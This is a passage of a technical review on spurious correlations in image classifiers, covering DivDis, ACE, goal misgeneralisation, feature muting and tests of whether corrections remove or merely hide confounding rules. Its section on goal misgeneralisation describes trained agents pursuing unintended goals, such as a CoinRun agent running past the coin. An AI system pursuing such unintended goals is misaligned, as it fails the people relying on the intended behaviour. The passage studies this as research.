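| Heavy make-up (big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

Group DRO was unlikely to do well here because the training sets had no minority groups. In a fairer comparison, the other methods were given some labelled images from the new setting, but DivDis with four labels still beat both standard training and last-layer retraining with 128. Standard training already did fairly well on wavy hair, however, and there DivDis slightly lowered performance on the worst group.

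DivDis produced a small gain on a naturally occurring confounder, the chest tubes visible in some X-rays of collapsed lungs. It raised the AUC on patients without a tube from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers had also balanced the unlabelled images so that half showed a tube, which requires someone to know about the tubes and label them.

### What ACE changes

DivDis works best when the two rules are statistically independent on the unlabelled images, which for balanced classes means that the rules disagree on half the images. If they disagree on only 10 per cent, a head that follows the bird and a head that follows the background have a mutual information of about 0.37, so the loss penalises this correct pair and favours heads that disagree more often. D-BAT's loss is ideal only if the rules disagree on every unlabelled image.

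Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed this on the digit-and-vehicle pictures. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the share of conflicting images moved away from each method's ideal. As the share approached zero, accuracy fell to chance for both methods.

ACE, short for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", asks the heads to disagree only on some of the images. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe concept extrapolation as reproducing the intended concept on new data when the labelled data fit several concepts. For two heads, ACE adds this term to the prediction loss:

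average over the k images in set A of [ℓ(0; head 1) + ℓ(1; head 2)] + average over the k images in set B of [ℓ(1; head 1) + ℓ(0; head 2)]

Set A contains the k unlabelled images on which the two heads are currently most likely to answer 0 and 1 respectively, and set B contains the k on which they are most likely to answer the reverse. The loss ℓ trains each head towards these answers, so the heads become more confident where they already disagree most. No other images affect this term.

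The user sets k by guessing a minimum share of conflicting images. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unlabelled images are conflicting, half in each direction. A guess of 10 per cent gives k = 50, and the correct pair of rules has zero loss. A guess of 50 per cent gives k = 250, which forces the heads to disagree on at least 400 images where the correct rules agree. A low guess makes this less likely, but it may allow other pairs of rules to reach zero loss too.

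Daniels and colleagues tested this on six datasets with perfect correlations, four of them image datasets, and varied the share of conflicting unlabelled images from 10 to 100 per cent. ACE with a guessed share of 10 per cent did best when the true share was 10 per cent. ACE with a guessed share of 50 per cent did best when the true share was 50 per cent or more, but did poorly when it was lower.

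The methods were also tested on the original Waterbirds dataset, which has some training images where the bird and background conflict. In the table, one head is scored on recognising the bird and the other on recognising the background.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
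| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, guess of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, guess of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's lead over DivDis on the worst group was only 3 points, and DivDis's results had a standard deviation of 8 points. The improvement was clearer in the background head, where ACE separated the two rules much more cleanly. That should make them easier for a person to tell apart, but the researchers used test labels rather than a person to decide which head was which.

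All these worst-group figures are well below the 91 to 93 per cent that Group DRO and last-layer retraining achieved with group labels. Lee, Yao and Finn reported at least 81.0 per cent for DivDis on this dataset, 13 points more than Daniels and colleagues measured. They had tuned it on labelled images from the new setting, while Daniels and colleagues tuned without such labels, so how a method is tuned seems to matter more than the difference between DivDis and ACE.

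### Aligned AI's benchmark and tank detector

Two of ACE's inventors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the study and had earlier published a benchmark called HappyFaces. Each picture in the benchmark shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD", but in some unlabelled pictures the word doesn't match the expression. A program must produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word. The score averages their accuracy over the four combinations of expression and word, so two identical classifiers that only read the word would score 75 per cent. Aligned AI reported that its method could beat DivDis, particularly when few unlabelled pictures were mismatched.

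Commenters questioned what the benchmark measures. One noted that a program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and use the labelled ones to identify two of them. The two ways of assigning the other two clusters then give the two classifiers. On this view, the benchmark tests clustering more than generalisation to new conditions. Another commenter asked what would stop people from cropping the picture to just the word or just the face. The replies agreed that this would be cheating on the benchmark, although engineers building a real product should use such knowledge. A third suggested that Waterbirds without its conflicting training images would be just as hard and more natural, and later research used that version.

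The company also recreated the tank legend. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and fine-tuned a pretrained network on them. The network separated the training pictures perfectly but mixed up tanks and forests in a less biased unlabelled set. The company's program then produced a second classifier, and the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show which one recognised tanks.

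This is the developer's own report, and its evidence is rows of 30 example pictures with no accuracy figures. The authors conclude that the first network used brightness, but they do not report changing a picture's brightness to see whether the answer changed. The first commenter asked for technical details, saying they did not know what to take from the post without them. The reply referred to a forthcoming paper.

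### Goal misgeneralisation

Aligned AI and Daniels et al. connect this problem to goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. Shah, Varma et al. (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when all the feedback during training was correct. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so a system can have one without representing it internally.

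Their examples include CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which is good evidence that it only hit the coin by accident. Training with the coin at random places in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to reach it anywhere; those levels served the same purpose as conflicting images.

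Shah and colleagues say that spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed in the same way, and they describe the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues as pursuing the goal of detecting the hospital. For a classifier that only outputs labels, calling this a goal adds little to calling it a confounding rule. The comparison is more useful for explaining why a competent system can do worse than a random one. An agent that had learned to follow a partner through a course scored far below random behaviour when the partner took the wrong route. A classifier that relies only on the background likewise does worse than a coin toss on images whose background conflicts with the label.

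Aligned AI applied ACE to CoinRun by letting an agent explore levels with the coin in random places, without rewards. The program produced two candidate reward functions and showed a person one high-scoring image for each. The person's single answer selected the function that rewarded reaching the coin. The company reported that the resulting agent's advantage over an agent that simply moves right was more than four times that of a normally trained agent. An agent that pursued both goals, with no human answer, had twice the normally trained agent's advantage. These multiples are hard to interpret without success rates, because the normally trained agent's advantage was small.

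One commenter asked how the method could work without much pretraining or specialised knowledge, and how anyone could know which features the method was choosing between. Another argued that an AI capable of scientific research must already be able to notice when two hypotheses fit its evidence and find a way to test them, so the most dangerous systems would be the least likely to fail in this way. That argument assumes a system able to resolve the ambiguity would also resolve it in people's favour.

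Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every function that fits the training data and deferring to people when the functions disagree. If the two bird rules conflict on 2 per cent of images, a person would have to judge 20 images in every 1,000. Disagreements would be more frequent with more functions, and the researchers warn that requiring all of them to agree may make a system too cautious.

### When the right rule is not among the candidates

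A person can choose only from the rules they are offered, and those rules can disagree with each other without being sensible. A flexible network can fit the training images and still label ten new images in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Benoit and colleagues prove that even a very large set of candidate rules can meet the requirement to disagree when none of them beats chance. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may learn to disagree over unrelated features.

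In practice, the result depends heavily on the network and its pretraining. Benoit and colleagues compared several networks on the fully confounded Waterbirds and on a set of household objects, always keeping the best candidate. The second-best network was 10 to 20 points behind the best, and adding candidates did not close the gap. On Waterbirds, with the second-best network for each method, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1 per cent as the number of candidates rose from two to five, and DivDis's stayed between 48 and 52 per cent.

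If there are no conflicting images, a person can still compare the features that the candidate rules use. Lee, Yao and Finn propose showing a Grad-CAM map for each head. On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. A person can therefore choose using only training images, although DivDis still needs conflicting images to create the heads.

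Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid that requirement too. Their classifiers compare parts of an image with stored examples called prototypes and add up the weighted similarities. The method, Proto-RSet, keeps the prototypes fixed and approximates the set of all weightings whose training loss stays below a limit. Near the best weighting w*, that set is an ellipsoid:

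½ × (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ limit − lowest loss

H is a matrix that describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. When a person rejects a prototype, the program keeps only the weightings that give that prototype zero weight. If none remain, it reports that the prototype cannot be removed within the limit. In the two-weight model, rejecting the confounder moves the weights from (1, 3) to (10, 0). This leaves the training margin unchanged and requires no conflicting image.

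Donnelly and colleagues computed the set in less than 20 minutes for each of the 18 combinations of dataset and network they tried, and applying a rejection takes seconds. But the guarantee covers only loss on the training data, where a confounder is helpful. After one rejection, the program roughly doubled the weight of a rather different prototype, and the mathematics does not prevent such a replacement from showing the same confounder.

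The person must also know the correct label, which for tissue images may require a pathologist. To label a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, the person must know whether the classifier is meant to recognise expressions or read words.

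## Is the rule deleted, hidden or replaced by another?

The best-studied corrections mostly leave the confounder encoded in the network and only weaken its influence on the prediction. That can be enough for good worst-group accuracy. But the rule may return if training continues, and an uncorrected confounder may cause more errors than before.

### Three meanings of "removed"

Someone who reports that a correction removed a confounding rule may be making any of three claims, which need different tests.

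| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The answers no longer depend on the confounder | Change the confounder in test images and count how many answers change |
| The features no longer encode the confounder | Train a new last layer to predict the confounder from the network's features |
| Later training does not bring the dependence back | Train further on ordinary images, then repeat the test on changed images |

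A network can pass the test on changed images while its features still encode the confounder. In the two-weight model, weights of 10 and 0 make the answer independent of the confounder, but later training could still use the confounder input. If the features contain no information about the confounder, nothing computed from them can depend on it. However, failing to read the confounder from the features with a new last layer is weak evidence that it is gone, because that layer can only find what a weighted sum of the features reveals.

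Encoding a confounder is not necessarily a fault. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models, argues that the aim should be to prevent new reliance on a factor during fine-tuning rather than to delete the factor, because the pretrained model may use it legitimately.

### Fine-tuning on images without the confounder

An obvious correction is to continue training on images without the confounder. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added a 3×3-pixel box to some of the training images, and its position indicated the class. After standard training, they fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without boxes.

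They then measured accuracy on four versions of the test images. The first had no box, the second had a box in the usual place for the class, and the third had a box in a random place. The fourth kept the box in place but replaced the photograph with one from another class, so its score is the share of answers that match the class indicated by the box. A network that ignores boxes should score about the same on the first three versions and about 10 per cent on the last. The table gives the results when 60 per cent of the original training images had a box.

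| Correction | No box | Usual box | Random box | Answers that follow the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

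The fine-tuned network was 76 per cent accurate on clean images, so testing it only on those would give no reason to suspect the rule. But when a box indicated a different class from the photograph, the network usually predicted the box's class.

In the two-weight model, the confounder input is 0 on a clean image, so each training step changes the confounder weight by η × g × 0 = 0. Fine-tuning can only increase the core weight. If the weights start at 1 and 3, the core weight has to pass 9 before the model classifies a conflicting image correctly, and the gradient becomes tiny long before that. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument for linear classifiers in general. Each step is a multiple of an input, so training cannot change the weights in a direction that none of the new images contain.

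Salman and colleagues also added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a network on the modified dataset, and fine-tuned it for other tasks. When the fine-tuning images contained no squares, the square still caused errors at test time. When squares were spread evenly over the new classes, fine-tuning all the layers removed the effect, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

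They found a similar limit with a natural confounder, gender. They trained a network to separate old faces from young ones on data with too many old men and young women. After its last layer was retrained on a set balanced by age and gender, the network still tended to label men "old". Balanced images are therefore not always enough for last-layer retraining, which also needs features that keep the confounder and the core feature reasonably separate.

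*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports more encouraging results for fine-tuning. On CelebA, adjusting the strength of the correlation in the fine-tuning data almost halved the bias inherited from pretraining, with no loss of performance. This fits the simple model, because images that contain the confounder can change its weight.

### What linear connectivity means

Lubana and colleagues explain their result with a geometric picture. Imagine every possible setting of a network's parameters as a point on a landscape whose height is the loss. Two trained networks are two low points. A straight line between them consists of the settings

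(1 − t) × θ₁ + t × θ₂, with t going from 0 to 1

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks' parameters. If the loss along this line never rises above a straight-line blend of the losses at its ends, the networks are linearly connected. If it does, there is a barrier between them.

They conjecture that two networks rely on different features if a barrier between them remains after one network's neurons are reordered to match the other's. In their experiments, fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate usually produced a network that was still connected to the original and still responded to the box. A large learning rate produced a barrier and a network that ignored the box. But a large learning rate can also destroy useful features from the earlier training, which defeats the purpose of fine-tuning.

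Two networks can follow different rules even when there is no barrier between them. In the two-weight model, the settings (10, 0) and (1, 3) follow different rules, but every point on the line between them has a margin of 10 on the training images, so there is no barrier. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models can be exceptions of this kind.

Their remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately creates a barrier. It minimises

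loss on clean images + |1 − loss on the original images at a random point on the line to the old network| + (1/K) × Σ (distance between average features on original and clean images)²

where K is the number of classes and the sum runs over them. The middle term raises the loss between the old and new networks, which pushes the new one towards a different rule. The last term favours a rule that ignores the box, by making the average features of each class similar with and without it. Both terms were needed for good results.

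The table shows that the method worked very well on CIFAR-10. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a confounding rule that used both the colour and the position of the box. When 90 per cent of the original images had a box, the corrected network scored 28.5 per cent without a box and 72.9 per cent with the usual one, and it followed the box on 46.0 per cent of the images with swapped photographs. Its features were therefore not "completely invariant" to the box, although the researchers describe them that way.

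The comparison also doesn't test last-layer retraining in its usual form, with balanced images, because the images used here had no confounder at all.

### What stays in the features

Last-layer retraining leaves the earlier layers untouched, so it cannot delete a confounder from the features they produce. The effect of a correction that trains the whole network is less obvious. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues investigated this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained networks in different ways, then retrained the last layer of each on balanced images. If Group DRO had produced better features than standard training, its advantage should have survived this step.

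On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 per cent with standard training and 90.6 per cent with Group DRO. After the last layers were retrained, it was 91.1 and 90.0 per cent respectively. Across six image and text datasets, no method that gave extra influence to small groups or classes was more than one or two points better than standard training after this retraining. The best Group DRO networks gained almost nothing from a new last layer, except where the retraining images were more recent than the original ones. This suggests that Group DRO's weighting was already close to the best possible for features that standard training would also have learned.

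Izmailov and colleagues also measured how well a new last layer could predict the confounder. For a network trained on Waterbirds without random changes to the images, the new layer predicted the background with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4 per cent. The network's features therefore encoded the background about as well as the bird. Training did not consistently make the background easier or harder to predict from the features. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict from many networks' features during standard training, so a confounder can become less predictable from the features without any correction.

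However, Waterbirds is a poor dataset for studying how features change. An ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2 per cent worst-group accuracy with only a new last layer. The network already had most of the features needed to recognise the birds, so Group DRO had little room to improve them.

Qiu and colleagues tracked the confounder during training. When the correlation was strong, the confounder remained easy to read from their networks long after they had learned the core feature, even with a penalty on large parameters. It gradually faded when only about 60 per cent of the examples were aligned.

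Their analysis explains why the confounder keeps some influence. Suppose one part of the network contributes a score γ_c towards the right class, and another contributes γ_s towards the class that the confounder indicates. If a share α of the examples is aligned, the average loss is

α × log(1 + e^(−(γ_c + γ_s))) + (1 − α) × log(1 + e^(−(γ_c − γ_s)))

Before the network learns the core feature, γ_c is 0 and the loss is lowest at γ_s = log(α / (1 − α)), or 2.9 when α is 95 per cent. As γ_c grows, the best value of γ_s falls, but only to about half that. With a core score of 5, it is still about 1.5. The margin on a conflicting image is then 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so the network classifies it correctly. As with the gradient penalty, though, the core feature outweighs the confounder without removing it, and the confounder can still determine the prediction when the bird is partly hidden.

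Qiu and colleagues also found that largely separate sets of neurons carried the two features. When they retrained the last layer on Waterbirds, it relied on 135 neurons to predict the bird and 72 to predict the background, with only 6 in common. This helps explain why last-layer retraining works. On the parity task, retraining left the confounder neurons in place but cut their average last-layer weight from 0.97 to 0.01, so the last layer hardly used them. The average weight of the core neurons also fell, from 1.53 to 0.57, but the ratio of core to confounder weight rose from 1.6 to 57.

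### Muting features without retraining

If the features that encode a confounder can be identified, a program can switch them off without changing the classifier's parameters. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts a list of features into a longer one in which most entries are close to zero, then reconstructs the original. Single neurons in a classifier often respond to both the core feature and the confounder, but the longer list tends to separate them.

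The method needs some images that people have labelled by class and confounder. It calculates how strongly each entry in the longer list correlates with the confounder's presence, zeroes the 1 per cent of entries with the highest correlations, and passes the reconstructed features to the unchanged last layer.

The researchers tested it on Waterbirds and on the skin-lesion task. The coloured patches in the skin-lesion task are bandages, and 0.5 per cent of the malignant lesions also had one. Their test set included malignant lesions with bandages, the conflicting images that Friedrich and colleagues' skin tests lacked. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images per group.

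| Network and task | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Muting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% |
| AlexNet, skin | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| AlexNet, birds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% |

Muting had its clearest advantage on the skin task with ResNet-50, although last-layer retraining came close with 200 labelled images per group, at 73.0 per cent against 74.8 for muting. Muting also worked on this task when all the labelled images were of benign lesions, which could help a hospital that has no photographs of cancers with bandages. It was less effective with AlexNet, an older network, where its worst-group accuracy on the birds reached only 50.3 per cent even with 200 labels per group, compared with 72.1 per cent for training on equal numbers from each group.

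For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy hardly changed until more than 70 per cent of entries were muted. Ahsan and colleagues see this as a sign that the confounder and the core feature are well separated. The result also suggests that most entries are unnecessary for the task. Muting random entries would have shown how much the choice of entries matters.

Muting hides the confounder from the last layer and deletes nothing from the classifier. Removing the autoencoder would restore the original classifier, with its rule intact. The study does not report whether the confounder can still be read from the reconstructed features.

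### "Removed" during inference

Wang and Lu (November 2026) report in *Inference Dynamics* that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". The classifier's parameters stayed fixed throughout the experiment, so the result does not show that a rule survived training to remove it, although the paper's title seems to suggest that correction fails in a more basic way.

They gave the classifier two versions of each image, the original and a copy with the confounder edited out. At one layer, they took the activations at the confounder's location in the original and replaced them with those from the edited copy. All the other activations still came from the original image. They then let the rest of the network finish the calculation and measured how much of the confounder's effect had gone:

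withdrawability = (original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score for the edited copy)

Suppose editing out the water lowers the "waterbird" score from 10 to 4. If a swap at an early layer lowers it to 4.5, the withdrawability is 5.5/6, or 0.92. If a swap at a late layer lowers it only to 9, the withdrawability is 1/6, or 0.17.

In 86 to 93 per cent of the cases Wang and Lu tested, withdrawability fell to a low level and stayed there, typically from about 60 per cent of the way through the network. They call this "evidence lock-in". It happens because each layer combines information from different places, so by the later layers the confounder has affected activations well outside its original location. Removing the confounder from the image itself would, by the definition of the measure, remove all of its effect.

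The result does matter for corrections that act on one location in a late layer. The Grad-CAM penalty, for example, applies a mask supplied by a person at the last convolutional layer, where information about the confounder may have spread beyond the masked area.

Wang and Lu also propose a correction, Evidence Reset. An added network selects a layer before lock-in and fills in the activations at the confounder's location from the surrounding activations. The method needs a mask of the confounder for every new image. On Waterbirds, they compared it with other corrections on worst-group accuracy and on "cue residual", which is meant to measure how much the predictions still differ from those for an image without the confounder.

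| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Cue residual |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 0.89 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 0.61 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 |

If these residuals are right, Group DRO and last-layer retraining corrected most of the wrong answers but left much of the background's effect on the probabilities. That agrees with the calculation for Qiu and colleagues' model. The exact values are hard to interpret, though, because by the paper's description the residual for an uncorrected network should be exactly 1, not 0.89. Evidence Reset also had an advantage on this measure because it was trained to match the predictions for images without the confounder.

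### When another confounder takes over

Most benchmarks have one known confounder, so they cannot show whether a correction moves a classifier from one confounding rule to another. In Friedrich and colleagues' skin experiment, maps highlighted dark corners after a penalty on the coloured patches, which hints at such a shift. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), named after an arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up, tested for such shifts directly.

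Each image in the UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95 per cent of training images. They vary independently within each class, so both match in 90.25 per cent of images and neither matches in 0.25 per cent.

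The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both confounders pointed to the wrong class. "Labels" are the confounder labels used in training.

| Method | Labels | Familiar accuracy | Fall, background wrong | Fall, object wrong | Fall, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
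| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Correcting for either the background or the object made errors caused by the other more common. With Group DRO, the drop in accuracy caused by the uncorrected confounder more than doubled. The same problem could occur if a person notices and marks only one confounder.

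Li and colleagues conclude that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others. That is one explanation, and the two-weight model supports it if we add a second confounder. Let the core, background and object inputs be y, 3y and 2y. Gradient descent from zero gives weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 2, and a training margin of 10 requires weights of about 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4. If a correction holds the background weight at zero during training, the same margin requires weights of 2, 0 and 4. The object weight almost triples because the object now supplies most of the margin that previously came from the background.

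But accuracy on images with a wrong object can fall even if reliance on the object stays the same. With the original weights, the margin on such an image is 0.7 + 6.4 − 2.9 = 4.3, so the model is right because of the background. If we set only the background weight to zero, the margin becomes 0.7 − 2.9 = −2.1 and the model is wrong. The falls in accuracy therefore don't show whether the correction increased reliance on the object or exposed existing reliance. Both may have happened, and the user faces the new errors in either case.

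Methods that guess the groups from early errors had a related problem. After one epoch, the standard network's answers agreed with the background on 82.6 per cent of balanced validation images. After two, agreement with the background had fallen to about 71 per cent, and agreement with the object had risen from about 61 to 71 per cent. Just Train Twice therefore helped more with the background when its first network trained for one epoch, and more with the object when it trained for two. Each version made errors due to the other confounder more common than standard training did.

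The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. They then retrained its last layer on images altered to counter one confounder at a time. Training with random watermarks reduced the fall in accuracy from 25.4 to 5.8 points. It hardly changed the model's reliance on backgrounds, for which the fall was 5.19 points before and 5.34 after. Training on images with altered textures or backgrounds raised the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so this is a difference of three images.

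Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles and weights the last layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy was 96.7 per cent on familiar images and fell by only 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. The method needs no confounder labels for individual images, but someone must know every confounder in advance and have a way to alter it, so the method doesn't protect against undiscovered ones.

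A later test on the same dataset, UrbanCars, was less favourable to Last Layer Ensemble. Wang and Lu measured worst-group accuracy averaged over two kinds of network, and found 72.1 per cent for Last Layer Ensemble, 68.9 for Group DRO and 77.3 for Evidence Reset. Li and colleagues' figures imply about 91 per cent for Last Layer Ensemble when both confounders are wrong. The difference shows how much these results depend on the set-up. Wang and Lu's main results do not report the two confounders separately, so they do not show whether correcting one made the other worse.

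### Does further training bring the rule back?

Builders often update a classifier with new images, which may contain the old correlation. In the two-weight model, the effect depends on how confident the corrected model is. If a correction leaves the core weight at 1 and the confounder weight at 0, and training continues on aligned images alone, the confounder weight grows three times as fast as the core weight. The model starts to misclassify conflicting images once the core weight reaches about 1.13 and the confounder weight about 0.38. If the correction had instead left the weights at 10 and 0, the loss would already be close to zero, and the model would take hundreds of millions of times as many steps to start misclassifying those images. A relapse is therefore more likely when the new images are difficult or belong to a new task, since they leave more error for the confounder to reduce.

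Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) studied a related case in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, training image classifiers on one task after another. In one set of experiments, the first task had no spurious correlation and the second had a strong one. After training on the second task, the classifier also relied more on the confounder when performing the first task. This happened with photographs in which colour or greyscale indicated the class, and with portraits in which gender indicated age. The effect was largest with ordinary fine-tuning and smallest when most of the network was frozen.

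When the researchers reversed the order and put the confounded task first, methods designed to prevent forgetting carried more of the confounder's influence into the new task. To remedy this, they store a small set of examples balanced by class and group, and retrain the last layer on it after the final task. This always reduced dependence on the confounder, with at most a slight loss of accuracy. However, their networks had no rule to correct before the second task, so the study shows that new data can introduce a rule into an old task, but not that a corrected rule comes back faster than a new one forms.

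*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026) shows how to test for that difference in language models. The experiment took models that had been trained to stop following certain cues and fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instructions. Cue following then rose, whichever method had been used to train them, and in the Gemma models the methods lost between 19 and 45 per cent of their improvement. But cue following also rose in the original model, which had never been corrected. After the researchers subtracted that increase, the relapse in every Gemma model was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. A relapse test on an image classifier would need the same control, an uncorrected network that goes through the same further training.
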